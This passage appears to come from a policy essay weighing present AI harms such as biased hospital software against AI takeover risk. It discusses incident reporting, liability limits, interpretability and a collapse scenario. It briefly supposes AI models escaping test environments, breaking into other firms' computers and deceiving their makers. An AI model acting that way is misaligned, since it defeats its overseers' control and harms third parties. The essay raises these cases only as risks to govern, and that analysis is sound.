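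Several researchers argue that people have to choose between the two concerns less often than the dispute suggests. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call it a mistake to see them as disconnected. They advise people who worry about the distant future to look at today's research and policies, because these will shape what is possible later. People who work on present harms could benefit from long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning. If hospitals get used to buying software whose makers refuse to explain how it works, companies may expect the same secrecy when a government later wants to inspect more dangerous systems.

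People can support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, call this an "incompletely theorised agreement", an idea they borrow from law. For example, one senator might support independent audits of AI because of biased hospital software and another because of rogue agents. But such alliances can break down over details, like whether the auditors should start with hospitals or with OpenAI.

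Price also cites Sætra and Danaher, who recommend that both sides borrow the methods of ordinary risk management. A chemical company plans for a spill next week and for laws that might close the business in 20 years, without treating either plan as a distraction from the other. It places each risk on a grid by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Then it decides whether to accept the risk, reduce it, pass it on to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it.

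Placing risks on a grid by likelihood and severity would make the argument calmer, but the board would still have to decide how much to spend on each. Extinction would go in the corner for unlikely but enormous harms, and biased software in the corner for common but smaller ones. Sætra and Danaher accept that some critics would refuse to take part, because those critics think choosing which risks to put on the grid is itself a political act.

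Kasirzadeh makes the most ambitious attempt to weigh the two kinds of harm, arguing that they aren't separate. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, a takeover in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms slowly weaken society, without a takeover, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. AI has filled public life with convincing fakes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and they no longer trust anyone enough to cooperate. Health and communication systems fail, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation doesn't recover.

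One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, as Covid showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict where they would lead. She answers that this is a reason to monitor them better.

Her argument works best for harms that weaken society as a whole, such as mass surveillance and disinformation, and less well for harms in medicine and education. In her story, hospitals fail because of the crisis rather than helping to cause it, and lost learning isn't among the harms that build up. People who have learned to accept whatever a chatbot tells them may be easier to manipulate, but no study has shown that this could help bring down a civilisation.

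Defending patients on the grounds that harm to them might contribute to human extinction can make that harm seem trivial, because any contribution from a wrongly refused nursing-home stay must be minute. The refusal matters much more because an old man needed care and didn't get it.

Kasirzadeh wants central control over the most advanced AI, together with separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks. This proposal doesn't depend on her story of collapse, since a body that monitored AI in healthcare would be useful to patients even if the collapse never came.

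### Measures that serve both

Incident reporting is probably the clearest measure that helps with both dangers. A law could require anyone who develops or uses AI for important tasks, including insurers and the makers of note-taking tools, to report serious failures to a public body within a few days. A hospital would report that its software had sent a sick patient home, and an AI company would report that a model had got out of its test environment. Investigators could then warn other hospitals or companies before the same thing happened to them.

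Liability also helps with both present harms and the risk of takeover, but not equally. Suppose hospital software injures one patient in 10,000 and its maker has to pay $500,000 for each injury. The expected cost is $50 per patient, so the company saves money by making any repair that prevents the injuries for less than $50 per patient. A company whose model breaks into another firm's computers has the same incentive to prevent harm, because the other firm can sue.

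The threat of lawsuits largely fails to deter companies from risking an AI takeover, because nobody would be left to sue and a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, its expected loss is at most $10 billion, or $125 for each of the 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues similarly observe that profits become irrelevant if humanity dies out. Governments would therefore need to inspect or restrict the most dangerous work in advance instead of relying on lawsuits.

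Some technical research also helps with both present harms and the risk of takeover. An article republished by the Future of Life Institute (2018) gives the example of interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its results. With good interpretability tools, doctors might have seen that the pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, and similar tools might one day show that a powerful model is deceiving its makers. According to the article, arguing over whose issue is better is itself a distraction.

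Takeover may still need special attention, even though many measures serve both purposes. Swoboda and colleagues examine an opposing argument that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or badly informed, and that we should correct those failings anyway. They reply that researchers may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Several teams could also each act sensibly and together produce something dangerous. The limits of liability are another reason to doubt that ordinary remedies are enough.

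### Where a choice remains

Some measures help with only one of the dangers. A new Illinois law requires large AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to set safety standards and be more open, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It may make a catastrophe less likely, but it won't make a small company that sells triage software to hospitals test the software on asthmatic patients.

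Officials who understand AI may be the scarcest resource. Moving them to work on takeover could leave a health ministry with none, but if they all examine insurers' programs, nobody can check whether a new model can escape its test environment. A new reporting law wouldn't remove this problem, because someone who understands AI would still have to read the reports.

Governments can make the choice easier by training more specialists and giving each body a clear job. A health regulator exists to protect patients, so it doesn't have to show that its work saves more lives on average than research on superintelligence. But the finance ministry that funds both the regulator and the research has to compare them when it decides how many specialists each can hire. It has to do this even though experts disagree about the probability of takeover and nobody has measured the value of lost learning.
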